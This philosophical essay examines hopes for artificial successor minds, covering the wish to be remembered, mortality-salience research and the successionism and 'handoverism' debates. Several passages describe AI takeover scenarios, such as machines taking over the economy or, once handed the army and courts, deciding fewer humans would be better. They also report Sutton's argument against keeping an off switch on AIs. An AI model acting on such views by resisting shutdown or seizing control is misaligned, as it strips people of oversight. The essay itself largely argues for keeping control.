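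In a footnote to his 2024 paper, Johnston says he wants two things together from survival. He wants to exist in the future, and he wants his life then to be an intelligible and worthy development of his life now. It is possible to have one without the other. Machines that finished mapping the sea floor might be a worthy development of a dead geologist's work, but she wouldn't be there to see the map. Conversely, an upload that still counted as her might have lost all interest in the sea.

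Someone who wants to exist in the future needs the surgeon with the scanner, but someone who wants only a worthy continuation could be satisfied with good pupils, which could be machines. When Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to think that human lives were already too long, and some asked what they would do if they outlived all their friends. It worried him that so many were resigned to dying. But people who are content to die can still care a great deal about who comes next.

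## The hope that future minds will understand and remember us

In his essay *Digital Descendants*, Sherman Clark thinks artificial minds might see and appreciate what humans cannot. He compares caring about them to the way his grandfather worked for descendants whose lives he would not see. Clark also hopes these minds will remember us, though he suspects that this hope is selfish.

The two hopes have different requirements. A mind that could take in the whole life of a rainforest at once would fulfil the first, even if it had never heard of human beings. To fulfil the second, it would need some record of us and enough interest to consult it. Understanding us would take more than that. A machine that held every birth certificate would remember us in a limited sense, but it might have no idea why people cried at funerals.

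The comparison with Clark's grandfather supports the first hope better than the second. A man who plants walnut trees for his great-grandchildren gets what he worked for if they eat the walnuts, even if they don't know who planted the trees. But Clark does remember his grandfather, and it is natural to want our descendants to remember us as we remember our ancestors.

### Two claims about the wish to persist

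A sceptic might say that both hopes are really about us, which could mean either of two things. The *persistence hypothesis* is the psychological claim that people hope for successor minds because they want to outlast their own deaths. The *debunking claim* is the normative view that if the hope comes from this wish, it gives nobody a reason to want successors. The hypothesis could be true even if the debunking claim is false. For example, successors might be well worth having even if a man thinks about them only because he is terrified of dying.

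The hypothesis also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a wish to persist is part of some people's hope, which Clark's admission makes plausible. The strong version is that they would not have the hope without the wish. Asking people directly may not settle this, because they can be wrong about their own motives. It is more useful to describe different kinds of successors and see whether people still have the hope.

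### Changing one feature at a time

In the starting case, human-made machines live well and remember us. Three changes to this case test what you want from it, and a fourth deals with a problem the others leave. The table shows whether each future would give you what you wanted.

| | You want to persist in their memory | You want to persist through your influence | You want what you value to continue | You want there to be good lives |
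|---|---|---|---|---|
| They flourish but forget us | No | Yes, if they still use what you left | Yes, if they carry it on | Yes |
| They remember us but live poorly | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| They are splendid but unrelated to us | No | No | Only by coincidence | Yes |
| They flourish and remember humanity, but nothing of yours has reached them | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If you would be nearly as glad of machines that forgot us as of machines that remembered us, you don't mainly want to be remembered. But you might still want to persist in another way. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* explains that psychologists distinguish between wanting later people to remember you as a good person and wanting to have a good effect on them. Such an effect can last after the person is forgotten. People still bake leavened bread, for example, though nobody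 knows who first made it.

Someone who cared only about being remembered would be satisfied by machines that recited our names for a thousand years in constant misery. Hardly anyone would want this, which counts against the strong version of the hypothesis but not much against the weak version. A man who wants a statue of himself may refuse to have slaves build it and still want the statue. A better test is how much of the machines' happiness you would give up to keep our memory alive. If you would accept their losing one hour of happiness in every thousand, but not one in ten, then you want them both to remember us and to be happy, and you care more about their happiness.

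The case of the unrelated successors tests Clark's first hope. Suppose astronomers found a distant civilisation that appreciated the universe far better than we do, would outlast us, and would never learn that we existed. If all we wanted was for someone to appreciate the universe, we could already be satisfied. Many people would feel that something was missing, but this wouldn't show that they wanted to persist, because the feeling could equally come from attachment. Someone can want her choir to outlive her without thinking of herself as living on in it.

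The last row distinguishes between these explanations. In it, the machines know our history and play our music, but no trace of you remains. Someone who hoped to persist as an individual would have lost everything she wanted, while someone attached to music or to humanity would have lost very little. Most people are already in roughly this position. They expect that in two hundred years nobody will know their names or be able to identify anything they did, yet many still want humanity to continue.

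A defender of the hypothesis could answer that these people count humanity as part of themselves, so they persist as long as it does. Clark, after all, hopes the machines will remember *us*. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis much less interesting, because if everything a person loves counts as part of her, every attachment is a wish to persist and no behaviour could be evidence against it. A wish for remembrance also isn't always about oneself. A man might want the machines to know about his sister, who died at six, without caring whether they knew about him.

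### What only survival could give

Scheffler comes close to accepting the weak version. He describes our efforts to pass on traditions and keep groups going as an attempt to extend "our selves and our values over time" in the face of death. These efforts can never completely succeed, he writes, because "Only survival could give us all of what we want". Since we can't have that, he compares us to Moses looking at a promised land he will not enter. He also notes that many people seem to feel that to be gone is to have nobody remember them.

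It matters that he says *all* of what we want. Suppose a woman is dying a month before her daughter's wedding. Only being there would give her all of what she wants, but she also wants the wedding to go well, and the second wish is not a substitute for the first. Similarly, we could want to survive and also want those who come after us to do well.

Even people who want literal survival don't want it only for their own sake. Scheffler points out that believers have hoped an afterlife would reunite them with the people they love, bring justice, and explain why the innocent suffer. He doubts that an afterlife spent entirely alone would have much appeal.

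If successors were a substitute for personal survival, we would expect them to matter less to people who believe in heaven. *Literal vs. Symbolic Immortality*, a psychology thesis, cites earlier research which found that belief in life after death and a feeling that one's identity will live on both protect people from worries about mortality. Scheffler accepts that religious belief may reconcile people too easily to the end of life on earth. But he thinks believers, too, would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, which would have no point in an infertile world. Fear of death wouldn't easily explain that loss of interest.

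Scheffler argues that we depend more on humanity's survival than on our own, and part of his case is that people who don't expect to survive death carry on quite happily. This also fits the persistence hypothesis, since a supporter could say they carry on because humanity's future gives them a substitute for their own survival.

### Immortality through later generations

Roman Altshuler (2020) argues in *The Significance of Future Generations* that Scheffler's work can give us hope for immortality. He draws on two earlier writers to make this argument.

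The political thinker Hans Morgenthau wrote "Death in the Nuclear Age" in 1961, when American magazines were picturing families emerging from their shelters to rebuild a few days after an attack. Morgenthau thought this optimism made war more likely. As religious belief declines, he argued, people stop counting on the immortality of the soul and try instead to secure the immortality of the world they leave behind. A peasant or the founder of a city can live on in what he made, even if anonymously, because he belongs to a chain of people who can use it and add to it. Nuclear war would break that chain, and would even make heroism impossible, since no historians would be left to record it.

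Morgenthau's account is close to the strong form of the persistence hypothesis. He holds that we want the human world to last because we want to last ourselves, and its survival is the closest we can come to that.

Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist, asked why we should do anything if we finish each project only to begin another. She rejected serving God as a justification for all our projects because people disagree about what God wants, and she rejected serving humanity because anyone who works for some people will be working against others. She answered that a finished project can be a starting point for somebody else, as when an engineer builds a bridge that other people cross to go wherever they choose.

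In Altshuler's reading, taking up any project involves wanting it to be open to others in this way. Beauvoir denies that this wish is egoistic, because our projects determine what is in our interest. An obvious objection, which Altshuler draws from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that if my taking up a project isn't enough to give it meaning, it is hard to see how a second person's taking it up could. Altshuler answers that the project only has to be something others could build on, whether or not they do.

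Beauvoir thinks other people can take up our projects only if they are free, which includes being free to ignore us. A machine built to revere its makers would reliably remember them, but it wouldn't be taking up their projects in her sense. Her account therefore supports hoping that successors will find something of ours worth continuing, but not designing them to guarantee it.

Altshuler goes further than either of them. He thinks that if others remember some of my thoughts after I die, or merely care about some of the things I care about, there is enough continuity, on Parfit's view of survival, for me to literally go on existing in a reduced form. This seems far too generous, since it implies that a dead stamp collector in Oslo could live on in a stranger in Lima merely because both cared about stamps.

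His other suggestion is more persuasive. Altshuler agrees with Scheffler that a wish for immortality isn't the only reason we care about later generations. He proposes that we may want to overcome death partly because we care about future people and would like to be among them. The dying woman, for example, wants to live another month because of the wedding. If he is right, finding that someone who hopes for successors also wishes to persist wouldn't show that the wish came first.

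But Altshuler also thinks our lives would lose their meaning, much as they would in the doomsday scenario, if another culture completely replaced ours and had no use for anything we did. Morgenthau, for example, never took comfort in the thought that other people might resettle the United States after a nuclear war. Altshuler recognises that nationalists say something similar about immigration, and answers that immigrants gradually merge with a culture rather than replace it, and that we can make things they will use. This answer would also apply to machines that joined human societies over several generations, but not to machines that took over in a year.

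### Lifton's modes of immortality

The psychiatrist Lifton (1970) describes a "sense of immortality" that connects each person to humanity's past and future. People can find it in five ways: through their descendants; belief in an afterlife or another spiritual victory over death; works and influences that outlast them; nature, which goes on without them; and experiences so intense that time and death seem to vanish, as mystics report.

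Clark's hope combines at least two of these, since artificial minds would be both descendants and works. Lifton thought that people had moved over history from literal promises of eternal life towards symbolic ones, though he noticed that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, was a return to the literal kind. Minsky and Moravec would also have people return to literal promises.

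Lifton didn't think this sense of immortality was a way of denying death. The encyclopedia entry *Immortality, Symbolic* quotes his 1979 claim that it may be "the most authentic psychological alternative to that denial". So he would accept much of the persistence hypothesis and see nothing discreditable in it.

### Reminding people of death

Psychologists have tried to test whether thinking about death makes people care about those who will live after them. Most of them work within *terror management theory*, which holds that people want to live, know they will die, and ease the resulting anxiety by attaching themselves to something lasting. Wade-Benzoni (2006), in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, predicted that reminders of death would make people more generous to future generations than to needy people now, although people usually give less the further off the beneficiaries are.

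She and her colleagues reported two experiments in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012). In the first, volunteers read either about a passenger's death in a freak aeroplane accident or a neutral story, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Legacy in Mind*. They then entered a lottery for $1,000 and could promise part of any winnings to a charity for poor communities. Some heard that the charity would help people now, others that it would help people in the future. The fundraising company MarketSmart, which also gives the average gifts, says the volunteers instead began with writing exercises about death or dental pain.

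| | Charity helps people now | Charity helps people in the future |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder of death | $258 | $100 |
| Reminder of death | $81 | $236 |

If the groups were the same size, people who thought about death gave $159 on average and the others gave $179. So the reminder changed whom people wanted to help without making them more generous overall. The rise in the right-hand column is what we would expect if people wished to persist, but the fall in the left-hand column is harder to explain, since feeding a hungry child today also has effects that outlast the donor.

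In the second experiment, volunteers played a vice-president of an energy company that had found a cheap new source of energy. They divided it between their own company and others, now and in the future, knowing that the others would make better use of it. Thoughts of death again made people more willing to share with later recipients. They also felt more affinity with those recipients, which the Association for Psychological Science interprets as a hope to live on through them, though people can feel affinity with others simply because they care about them.

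Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*, ran a simpler test with 299 Americans. Participants wrote about their own deaths, a visit to the dentist or grocery shopping. After a short word puzzle, they chose whether the needs of current or future generations should have priority. Of those who wrote about death, 63.2% prioritized future generations, compared with 51.5% of those who wrote about the dentist and 45.7% of those who wrote about shopping.

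The difference between the death and shopping groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the death and dentist groups was not (p = 0.10). Writing about the dentist put people in about as bad a mood as writing about death, so the experiment can't show that thoughts of death had any effect that another unpleasant thought wouldn't. Participants also rated the United Nations' sustainable development goals. Those who had written about death considered the social goals less important than either of the other groups did, and the ecological goals less important than the shopping group did. This is odd if thinking about death makes people want to leave the world in good order.

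The wider theory has a poor record in large replications. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues) repeated a classic study in which Americans who had thought about death defended their country more strongly against criticism. It failed to find the effect, with or without help from the original researchers. Across 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, the average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) reanalysed the data in many ways, and most analyses gave evidence against the effect.

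*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more replication attempts, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States. These are more relevant here because they also measured how willing people were to help others. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, points out that the published studies contain hardly any effects in the wrong direction. Small studies should produce some of these by chance even when a theory is true, so finding so few suggests that researchers left disappointing results unpublished.

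A *Registered Replication Report* from 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with 3,447 participants, supported one part of the theory by finding that reminders of death brought thoughts of death to mind, especially when researchers measured those thoughts immediately. The effect on people's behavior is much less certain. None of these replications repeated the lottery or energy experiment, so they don't directly refute the findings about legacy. But they make it unwise to rely heavily on two experiments and a third with a mixed result.

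Even if the findings are sound, they support only the weak version of the hypothesis. People who hadn't thought about death still promised the future charity $100, and nearly half of the shoppers in Hu's study put future generations first. Thoughts of death may increase a concern people already have.

Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni found in *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* that thinking about their legacy led people to leave more of their wealth to causes beyond the family. According to *Ingroup favoritism*, however, people tend to imagine future others as members of their own group, so legacy motives may do little for outsiders. Someone who thought of machines as outsiders might therefore strongly want a legacy but have no interest in leaving it to them.

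### Would they want to remember us?

Charles Rubin argues against this hope in an essay in The New Atlantis. He thinks the break between us and self-designing machines would be too great to describe them as what "we" will become, as enthusiasts do. He compares us to the large-eyed lemur among our distant ancestors. It could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified by ours, yet we probably have far more in common with it than such machines would have with us.

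Some enthusiasts expect the machines to bring back the dead. Rubin asks why the machines would bother. A person might want to revive an ancestor out of love or curiosity, but those are human characteristics. He considers the reply that something of us would persist in the machines' software, as some people think a reptilian brain persists in ours. He answers that evolution left us with old parts because it can only build on what is there, whereas the machines could decide what to keep. Enthusiasts who describe human life as a list of defects have given the machines little reason to keep much of it. Even the desire for immortality comes from our limitations, which the machines wouldn't have.

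This is a more serious problem for Clark's second hope than for his first. Minds with no interest in us could still appreciate a great deal that we can't. But if Rubin is right that we can't understand their motives, we also can't be confident that they would be able to appreciate anything.

Rubin's argument doesn't show that such minds would forget us, however, because it holds that we can't predict what they would care about. Humans have no practical need for trilobites but have still named them and put them in museums. Rubin also has in mind machines that redesign themselves without limit. Machines that developed slowly among people, as Altshuler's immigrants do, might stay interested in us because we had been part of their lives.

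Rubin calls the whole vision a delusion that promises things "to beings who will not be there to enjoy them". That is a fair complaint against anyone who offers successor minds as a way to escape death. But Clark's grandfather wasn't deluded when he worked for things he would not live to enjoy, because he didn't expect to enjoy them.

### Does the origin of a hope discredit it?

According to the debunking claim, if the persistence hypothesis were true of someone, her hope would give her no reason to want successors.

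Scheffler says that explaining how the wish for a connection to the future evolved doesn't make it any less real, and he says the same of parental love. He also answers the objection that taking comfort in friends who will outlive us is irrational because they will soon die too. If we make no error of reasoning and rely on no false belief, he says, it is unclear what the criticism is.

The reply works because we judge desires and beliefs by different standards. If I believe that a bridge is safe only because I am in a hurry to cross it, I should stop trusting the belief, since my hurry has nothing to do with the strength of the bridge. My desire to reach the other side isn't a claim about the bridge, so it can't turn out to be false. Many good things also begin with concern for oneself. A woman who becomes a cardiologist because her father's early death left her frightened for herself can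 still have excellent reasons to treat her patients.

So the debunking claim doesn't hold in general. If successors would have good lives, the impartial reason to want them doesn't depend on why anyone first thought of it. A wish to persist can also provide a self-regarding reason, just as wanting to see the sea is a reason to go to the coast. But Scheffler's reply only removes an objection. It doesn't show that what we want is worth having or that other people should help us get it.

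The self-regarding origin of a hope matters when the hope affects what someone believes. Clark's hopes depend on predictions about what artificial minds will be able to appreciate and whether they will take an interest in us. A person who badly wants these minds to remember her has a motive to overrate evidence that they understand her, such as a chatbot talking warmly about her life. She needn't give up the hope, but she should check her view of the evidence against the judgement of someone who doesn't share the hope. Scheffler's defence doesn't cover her if she half believes that she will be there to enjoy their gratitude, because she is then relying on a false belief.

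Her motive also matters when she asks other people to make sacrifices. Wanting the machines to remember her is a good reason for her to leave them her diaries, but a poor reason for her neighbours to accept a risk to their children. If she argues that the machines would be good for the universe, but she would lose interest on learning that they would forget her, her neighbours are entitled to know that. The impartial argument might still be sound, but they should examine it without relying on her enthusiasm.

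The hope of being remembered could also harm the successors. Parents who have a son to carry on the family business may love him, but their motive gives them a reason to discourage him from becoming a dancer. Designers who wanted above all for machines to remember them would have a similar reason to make devotion to humanity hard to outgrow. They might be tempted to accept the one hour in ten that most of us would refuse, and the machines would have no say until after they were built.

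## The "worthy successor" movement and the case for preferring humans

Some people who want artificial successors don't much care whether the machines remember us. In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes such a successor as an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that.

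Successionism is the view that humanity should welcome or bring about its succession by AI. Not everyone at the symposium accepted the label. Some hoped to improve human beings, and a biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with us, though he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AI models that had learned from human writing. This would not comfort someone who hoped to survive in person, since such a model carries almost nothing of any one writer's mind.

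### The flame and the torch

In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. Consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, he said, but we may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread it much further, and have kinds of experience we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

On this view, a worthy successor must be conscious and able to take consciousness further than we can. The consciousness requirement rules out the unfeeling robots that Lavazza and Vilaça would accept as a last resort.

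The second condition is hard to check because we can't tell in advance whether a successor would have experiences that are valuable in ways we can't imagine. We can sometimes recognise abilities greater than our own, as when a chess player loses to a stronger opponent. But chess has agreed rules for who wins, and we have no such rules for judging unfamiliar kinds of value.

Because a torch can light another without going out, Faggella's image supports creating conscious machines if they would have good lives, but not getting rid of humans. To argue for that, he would need a further premise, such as Shiller's claim that artificial beings would make better use of the resources we consume.

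Faggella also hosts The Trajectory, a podcast on what should come after humanity, and his guests' answers need not involve replacing humans. In one episode, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, he interviews Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI alignment and the foundations of value. The successor in the title is a civilisation, which could have human members.

Other enthusiasts base their values on where they think the universe is heading. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement called effective accelerationism, describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, according to Vox. But a tendency in nature doesn't tell us what to value. The universe also tends towards disorder, and that gives us no reason to promote disorder. Defining value as some measurable quantity, such as complexity, doesn't work either. By some measures random noise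 is maximally complex, so the best possible universe would consist of random noise.

### Sutton's case for letting go

The best-known scientist to defend succession is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2025. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and we should not resist it, even though the machines might "displace us from existence".

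Sutton's main argument compares AIs to children. In an interview relayed by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether you would want a button to turn your child off if it did the wrong thing. He thinks people wrongly assume that we should want to control AIs. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The interview comes from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price. Landymore notes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics".

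Parents don't want an off button for their children, partly because they don't need one. A child is weak for many years, which gives her parents time to find out what she is like, and if she becomes violent as an adult, the police can stop her. No parent would knowingly have a child who might kill everyone in the country and whom nobody could stop. The comparison between children and machines is a good argument against treating a sentient machine as an appliance, but it doesn't support giving up control before we know what the machine will do.

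Even if DNA isn't sacred, that doesn't help Sutton much. A man who loves his brother isn't attached to his brother's genome, and he would object to someone killing his brother even if the killer kept a blood sample. Sutton has a better argument in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, where he says that our understanding, intelligence and consciousness can go on "without meat humans". This is close to the view that certain capacities and achievements are what make up humanity. But even if those survived, the people alive now would not, and most of them want to live. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, responding to Sutton and to Google's co-founder Larry Page, compares what the two men want to playing dice.

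### Predicting it, welcoming it and bringing it about

Someone can believe that AI will succeed us without thinking it would be good, just as a doctor can expect a patient to die without wanting it. Someone can also think it would be good without believing that anyone is entitled to bring it about.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, predicts that humans could lose control of the economy to AI, though he doesn't consider this a positive vision. In *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture at Harvard, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to hand over control. If this happened throughout the economy, humans would lose control of it without anyone having decided that they should. Ball says many people in San Francisco expect something like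 this but rarely say so.

Sutton moves quickly from saying that succession is inevitable to saying that we shouldn't resist it. If it is inevitable, trying to prevent it may be a waste of effort, but people could still delay it or influence what kind of machines succeed us. Whether it happens depends partly on what engineers, investors and governments do. If enough of them stop resisting because they think resistance is futile, the prediction may come true for that reason alone.

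It is often unclear what people are claiming when they talk about succession. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that we could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or merge with it successfully. In May 2026 he wrote that his company wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* presents this as a reversal. But the first statement was mainly a prediction about our options and the second is about OpenAI's aims, so he could consistently believe both.

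Letting machines govern is also different from letting them replace us. In the autumn of 2026, critics began to use the word "handoverism" for plans to put AI in charge. *Against Against Handover*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes this from "true successionism", in which AIs take over and kill humans or override their interests. A handoverist puts human interests first but thinks trustworthy AIs in positions of power might serve those interests better than politicians do. Soldiers today can refuse to help a president seize power. If machines replaced them, for example, we might want the machines to be loyal to democracy rather than to whoever gave the orders. A bolder proposal is to let each voter train an AI to represent her in a legislature.

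Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that most high-stakes decisions should be transferred to AIs once they are aligned and well tested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea after an Axios report linked him with it. In his reply, reprinted in *Being Against Handoverism*, he says that even if autocracy were more efficient than democracy, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination, and that the same applies to government by AI. *Being Against Handoverism* is gloomier, arguing that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad or wouldn't last, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

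Handing power to machines could still lead to succession. If their values changed after we had given them the army and the courts, they might decide that fewer humans would be better, and we could not overrule them. Someone who wants humans to survive therefore needs to know both whether the machines would use their power kindly at first and whether we could take it back.

### Preferring one's own kind

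Nina Panickssery, who has argued against successionism online, says she opposes it because she prefers her own kind. She prefers her family to random people with similar traits, and she wouldn't agree to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She feels the same about humanity. She doesn't claim this preference is objectively correct, just as she doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to their own.

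The comparison shows why better successors might not be an improvement for us. A man whose daughter does badly at school may want to help her, but he doesn't want a different daughter with higher marks. This is the conservatism that Scheffler and Cohen defend, applied to people.

It is less clear that we can be attached to humanity as we are to our families. We share a history with our siblings, but not with most of the eight billion people alive, let alone with people who will live in ten thousand years. One critic of the case against successionism said he felt no more attached to humans of that distant time than to a civilisation of machines. Panickssery's argument gives him no reason to feel otherwise, since it only defends people who already share her preference against the charge of irrationality.

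The philosopher Bernard Williams defends a similar loyalty in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He argues that we can put humans first without claiming that they have any special importance in the universe. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to it, and we can't be overestimating our importance to it if we never claimed any. We can put humans first because they matter more *to us*, and we are the ones deciding what to do.

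This is a good answer to Faggella, who contrasts tying our moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" with asking cosmic questions. If Williams is right, a person who prefers machines is offering a human opinion about what is valuable, not judging from a cosmic point of view, and he has to persuade the rest of us in terms we can accept.

But many arguments for successors don't rely on a cosmic viewpoint. Shiller's, for instance, starts from a concern for future generations that most humans share, so Williams's objection to that viewpoint doesn't apply to it.

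### Is it like racism?

Critics call a preference for our own species "speciesism", by analogy with racism. Larry Page accused Elon Musk of it in 2015, when Musk disagreed with him about letting digital minds take over. The charge is serious because a racist can also say he just prefers his own kind.

Williams thinks preferring humans works differently from racism. Racists rarely treat "he's white" as reason enough. They usually support it with false claims, for instance that other races are stupid or dangerous. But if a stranger is drowning, "she's a human being" is reason enough to help her.

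This may describe how most racists argue, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the ones who argue differently. A man might admit that other races are as clever and kind as his own and still refuse to let them live in his town. His prejudice would be more honest, but it would be no more acceptable, mostly because of what it does to the people he excludes, who need homes as much as he does.

Declining to create a machine likewise doesn't deprive an existing individual of anything, though Shiller would say we can still have strong reasons to choose better lives. Once conscious machines exist, the comparison with racism is much more worrying. Loyalty to humans might justify giving our last medicine to a human child, but it couldn't justify torturing a machine for fun or ignoring its pain because it isn't one of us. So a preference for human successors is easier to defend than a general disregard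 for artificial minds.

Panickssery also says that biology has hardwired her preference, but this doesn't strengthen her case, because we still have to decide which inherited urges to endorse. One critic replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to resist it. Most people who think carefully about such urges still endorse love for their families but not suspicion of foreigners. Love for humanity seems more like love for family, at least when it doesn't require cruelty to anyone else.

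Williams ends with a story about benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know a great deal about us and conclude that the world would be better if they removed us. Some humans might agree and help them. He thinks the only question left would be which side you were on. The story is a powerful example for successors who arrive from outside, but people may have raised artificial successors themselves, in which case it isn't obvious who is on whose side.

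### Heirs we have raised

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that artificial minds already count as our descendants. In the general sense used in the theory of evolution, he says, a thing's descendants are whatever it causes that shares its tendencies and can pass them on. Humans have long evolved mainly through culture, so an AI that inherits our culture is literally our descendant, even without our DNA. Since evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, he thinks we should indulge AIs.

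Hanson also says that the descendants who most deserve indulgence are those that inherit more from us, need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. An AI that left no room for human children would badly fail the third condition, however much it had inherited from us. His definition may also give us the wrong reason to love our descendants. A reader objected that people rarely care about descendants merely for being descendants, but care about particular people they know and about humanity. A woman may love her adopted son more than a biological grandson she has never met, for reasons that have nothing to do with evolutionary theory.

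A different critic of the case against successionism argues from affection. He imagines a man in the future who knows an AI called Claude 17 and finds it compassionate, intelligent and poetic. The man prefers it to himself and to any child he might have, so he lets it continue as his descendant instead of having children. He does this because he loves Claude 17, not because he is trying to maximise anything.

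A defender of partiality can't easily object to this man's choice. If Panickssery can prefer her relatives without a cosmic justification, he can prefer his friend. She has said she can accept distant descendants very different from herself because she values every organism in the chain that leads to them. Parents extend this chain by adoption as well as birth. If her granddaughter adopted a machine and loved it, Panickssery might have the same kind of reason to value it as she would any great-grandchild.

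The critic then asks why, if you think you will rightly feel this way in fifty years, you shouldn't feel it already. But expecting to love someone isn't the same as loving them. A young woman may be fairly sure that she will marry one day and still have no reason to give her savings to an unknown husband. The man's experience of Claude 17 would justify his love for it, and nobody has that experience yet. Another participant in the debate says that before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and feel the joy he feels when he watches a child play and learn. That seems a reasonable condition, and it is a reason not to rush into accepting a successor.

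The man's love also gives him a reason to favour only Claude 17. It doesn't give his neighbour a reason to favour Claude 17 over her son, or either of them a reason to prefer machines in general. If everyone happened to make the same choice as him, humanity would die out without anyone having acted against their own attachments. People attached to humanity itself could be heartbroken about this, but it would be very different from a company deciding for everyone.

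Partiality toward humanity doesn't protect humans by itself. If each of us may pursue what we love without justifying it to anyone, so may the engineers who love the machines they are building, and so may the machines. The strongest, who might well be the machines, would then get what they want. Someone who defends humanity because it is her own therefore also needs at least one principle that everyone has to respect, such as not taking other people's lives or futures without their agreement.

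### Counting connections

A 2026 paper on "Eigenism" proposes valuing minds by their connection to a community, and its mathematics penalises rapid replacement. A toy calculation that isn't from the paper shows how a similar rule could make the speed of replacement matter.

Suppose a community has 100 people, each with a weight of 1, and machines replace people as they die. A machine's weight is the average weight of the 99 minds it lives with in its first decade, counting machines that arrived in the same decade as 0 because they have no ties yet. If ten machines arrive in the same decade, each lives with 90 people and 9 other newcomers, so each gets a weight of 90/99, or about 0.91. If all 100 arrive at once, each lives only with other newcomers and gets a weight of 0.

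| How machines replace the 100 people | Total weight at the end |
|---|---|
| All 100 in one decade | 0 |
| 50 in each of two decades | 38 |
| 10 in each of ten decades | 85 |

All of these cases end with no humans and the same number of machines. The totals differ only because slow replacement lets each group get to know the minds that came before it. This fits the judgement that machines we had taught and lived with would be better heirs than strangers who arrived as we died out.

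But the rule is an unattractive measure of how much a mind matters. A hermit would count for less than a popular neighbour, and a friendless machine's agony would not count at all. The result also depends on starting with humans at 1. Machines that started with themselves could use the same arithmetic to show that we hardly matter. The rule is more plausible as a measure of how far a later community continues ours, a separate question from how kindly we should treat its members. Even then, someone attached to human beings as such would think 85 far too high.

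### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit explains the appeal of successionism as a product of cultural evolution. People who work on powerful AI feel tension between their work and what it might lead to, and this tension grows the closer they are to the work and the sooner they expect it to succeed. They therefore look for beliefs that make them heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future. Some conclude that it is better for the good guys to build AI first, or that the risk isn't very high. Others decide that it would be fine for AI to succeed us, which Kulveit calls less common but unsurprising.

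This explanation is plausible, and we could test it. If he is right, successionism should be more common among people who build advanced AI than among equally well-informed people who don't, and it should become more common among the builders as they come to expect success sooner. We can't settle this from the symposium, because Faggella chose the guests.

As with the wish to persist, explaining why an idea appeals to people doesn't show that it is false, but Kulveit's account can weaken the evidence that other people's agreement provides. Suppose you know nothing about the arguments and think succession is as likely to be good as bad, then learn that a clever engineer at an AI company thinks it would be good. If engineers like her had a 30% chance of believing this when it was true and a 5% chance when it was false, her opinion should raise your confidence from 50% to about 86%. If the tension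 at work raised their chance of believing it when it was false to 25%, her opinion should raise your confidence only to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why agreement is weaker evidence when people would be likely to hold a view even if it were wrong.

Most people would like to believe that nothing could replace them, so the popularity of that belief isn't strong evidence for it either.

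### Who may decide?

Nobody has asked most people alive whether they agree to be succeeded by machines. Vox expects the average person to find the symposium's answers repugnant, and surveys find that most people consider human extinction bad. Yet very few people can build advanced AI. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies Silicon Valley culture, points out that the personal beliefs of this small group could shape decisions for a whole civilisation.

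Faggella doesn't want to hide the question from the public. On a London Futurists podcast, he discussed a "political singularity", the moment when people realise that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions. But a public debate is useful only if it can still change the outcome, and companies might already have built such an AI by the time most people take an interest.

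A majority vote couldn't justify a succession that would kill everyone, because a majority isn't entitled to give away other people's lives. If 60% voted for it, the other 40% would have as strong a complaint as if there had been no vote. But a man who leaves his house to an AI instead of having children needs nobody's permission. The difficult cases are in between. Machines might kill nobody but own most of the land and do nearly all the work, so that people who want human children can't afford them, or a well-meaning government might decide that it is cruel to have a child without enhancing it first. In either case, people who had never agreed to succession would have no real way to refuse it.

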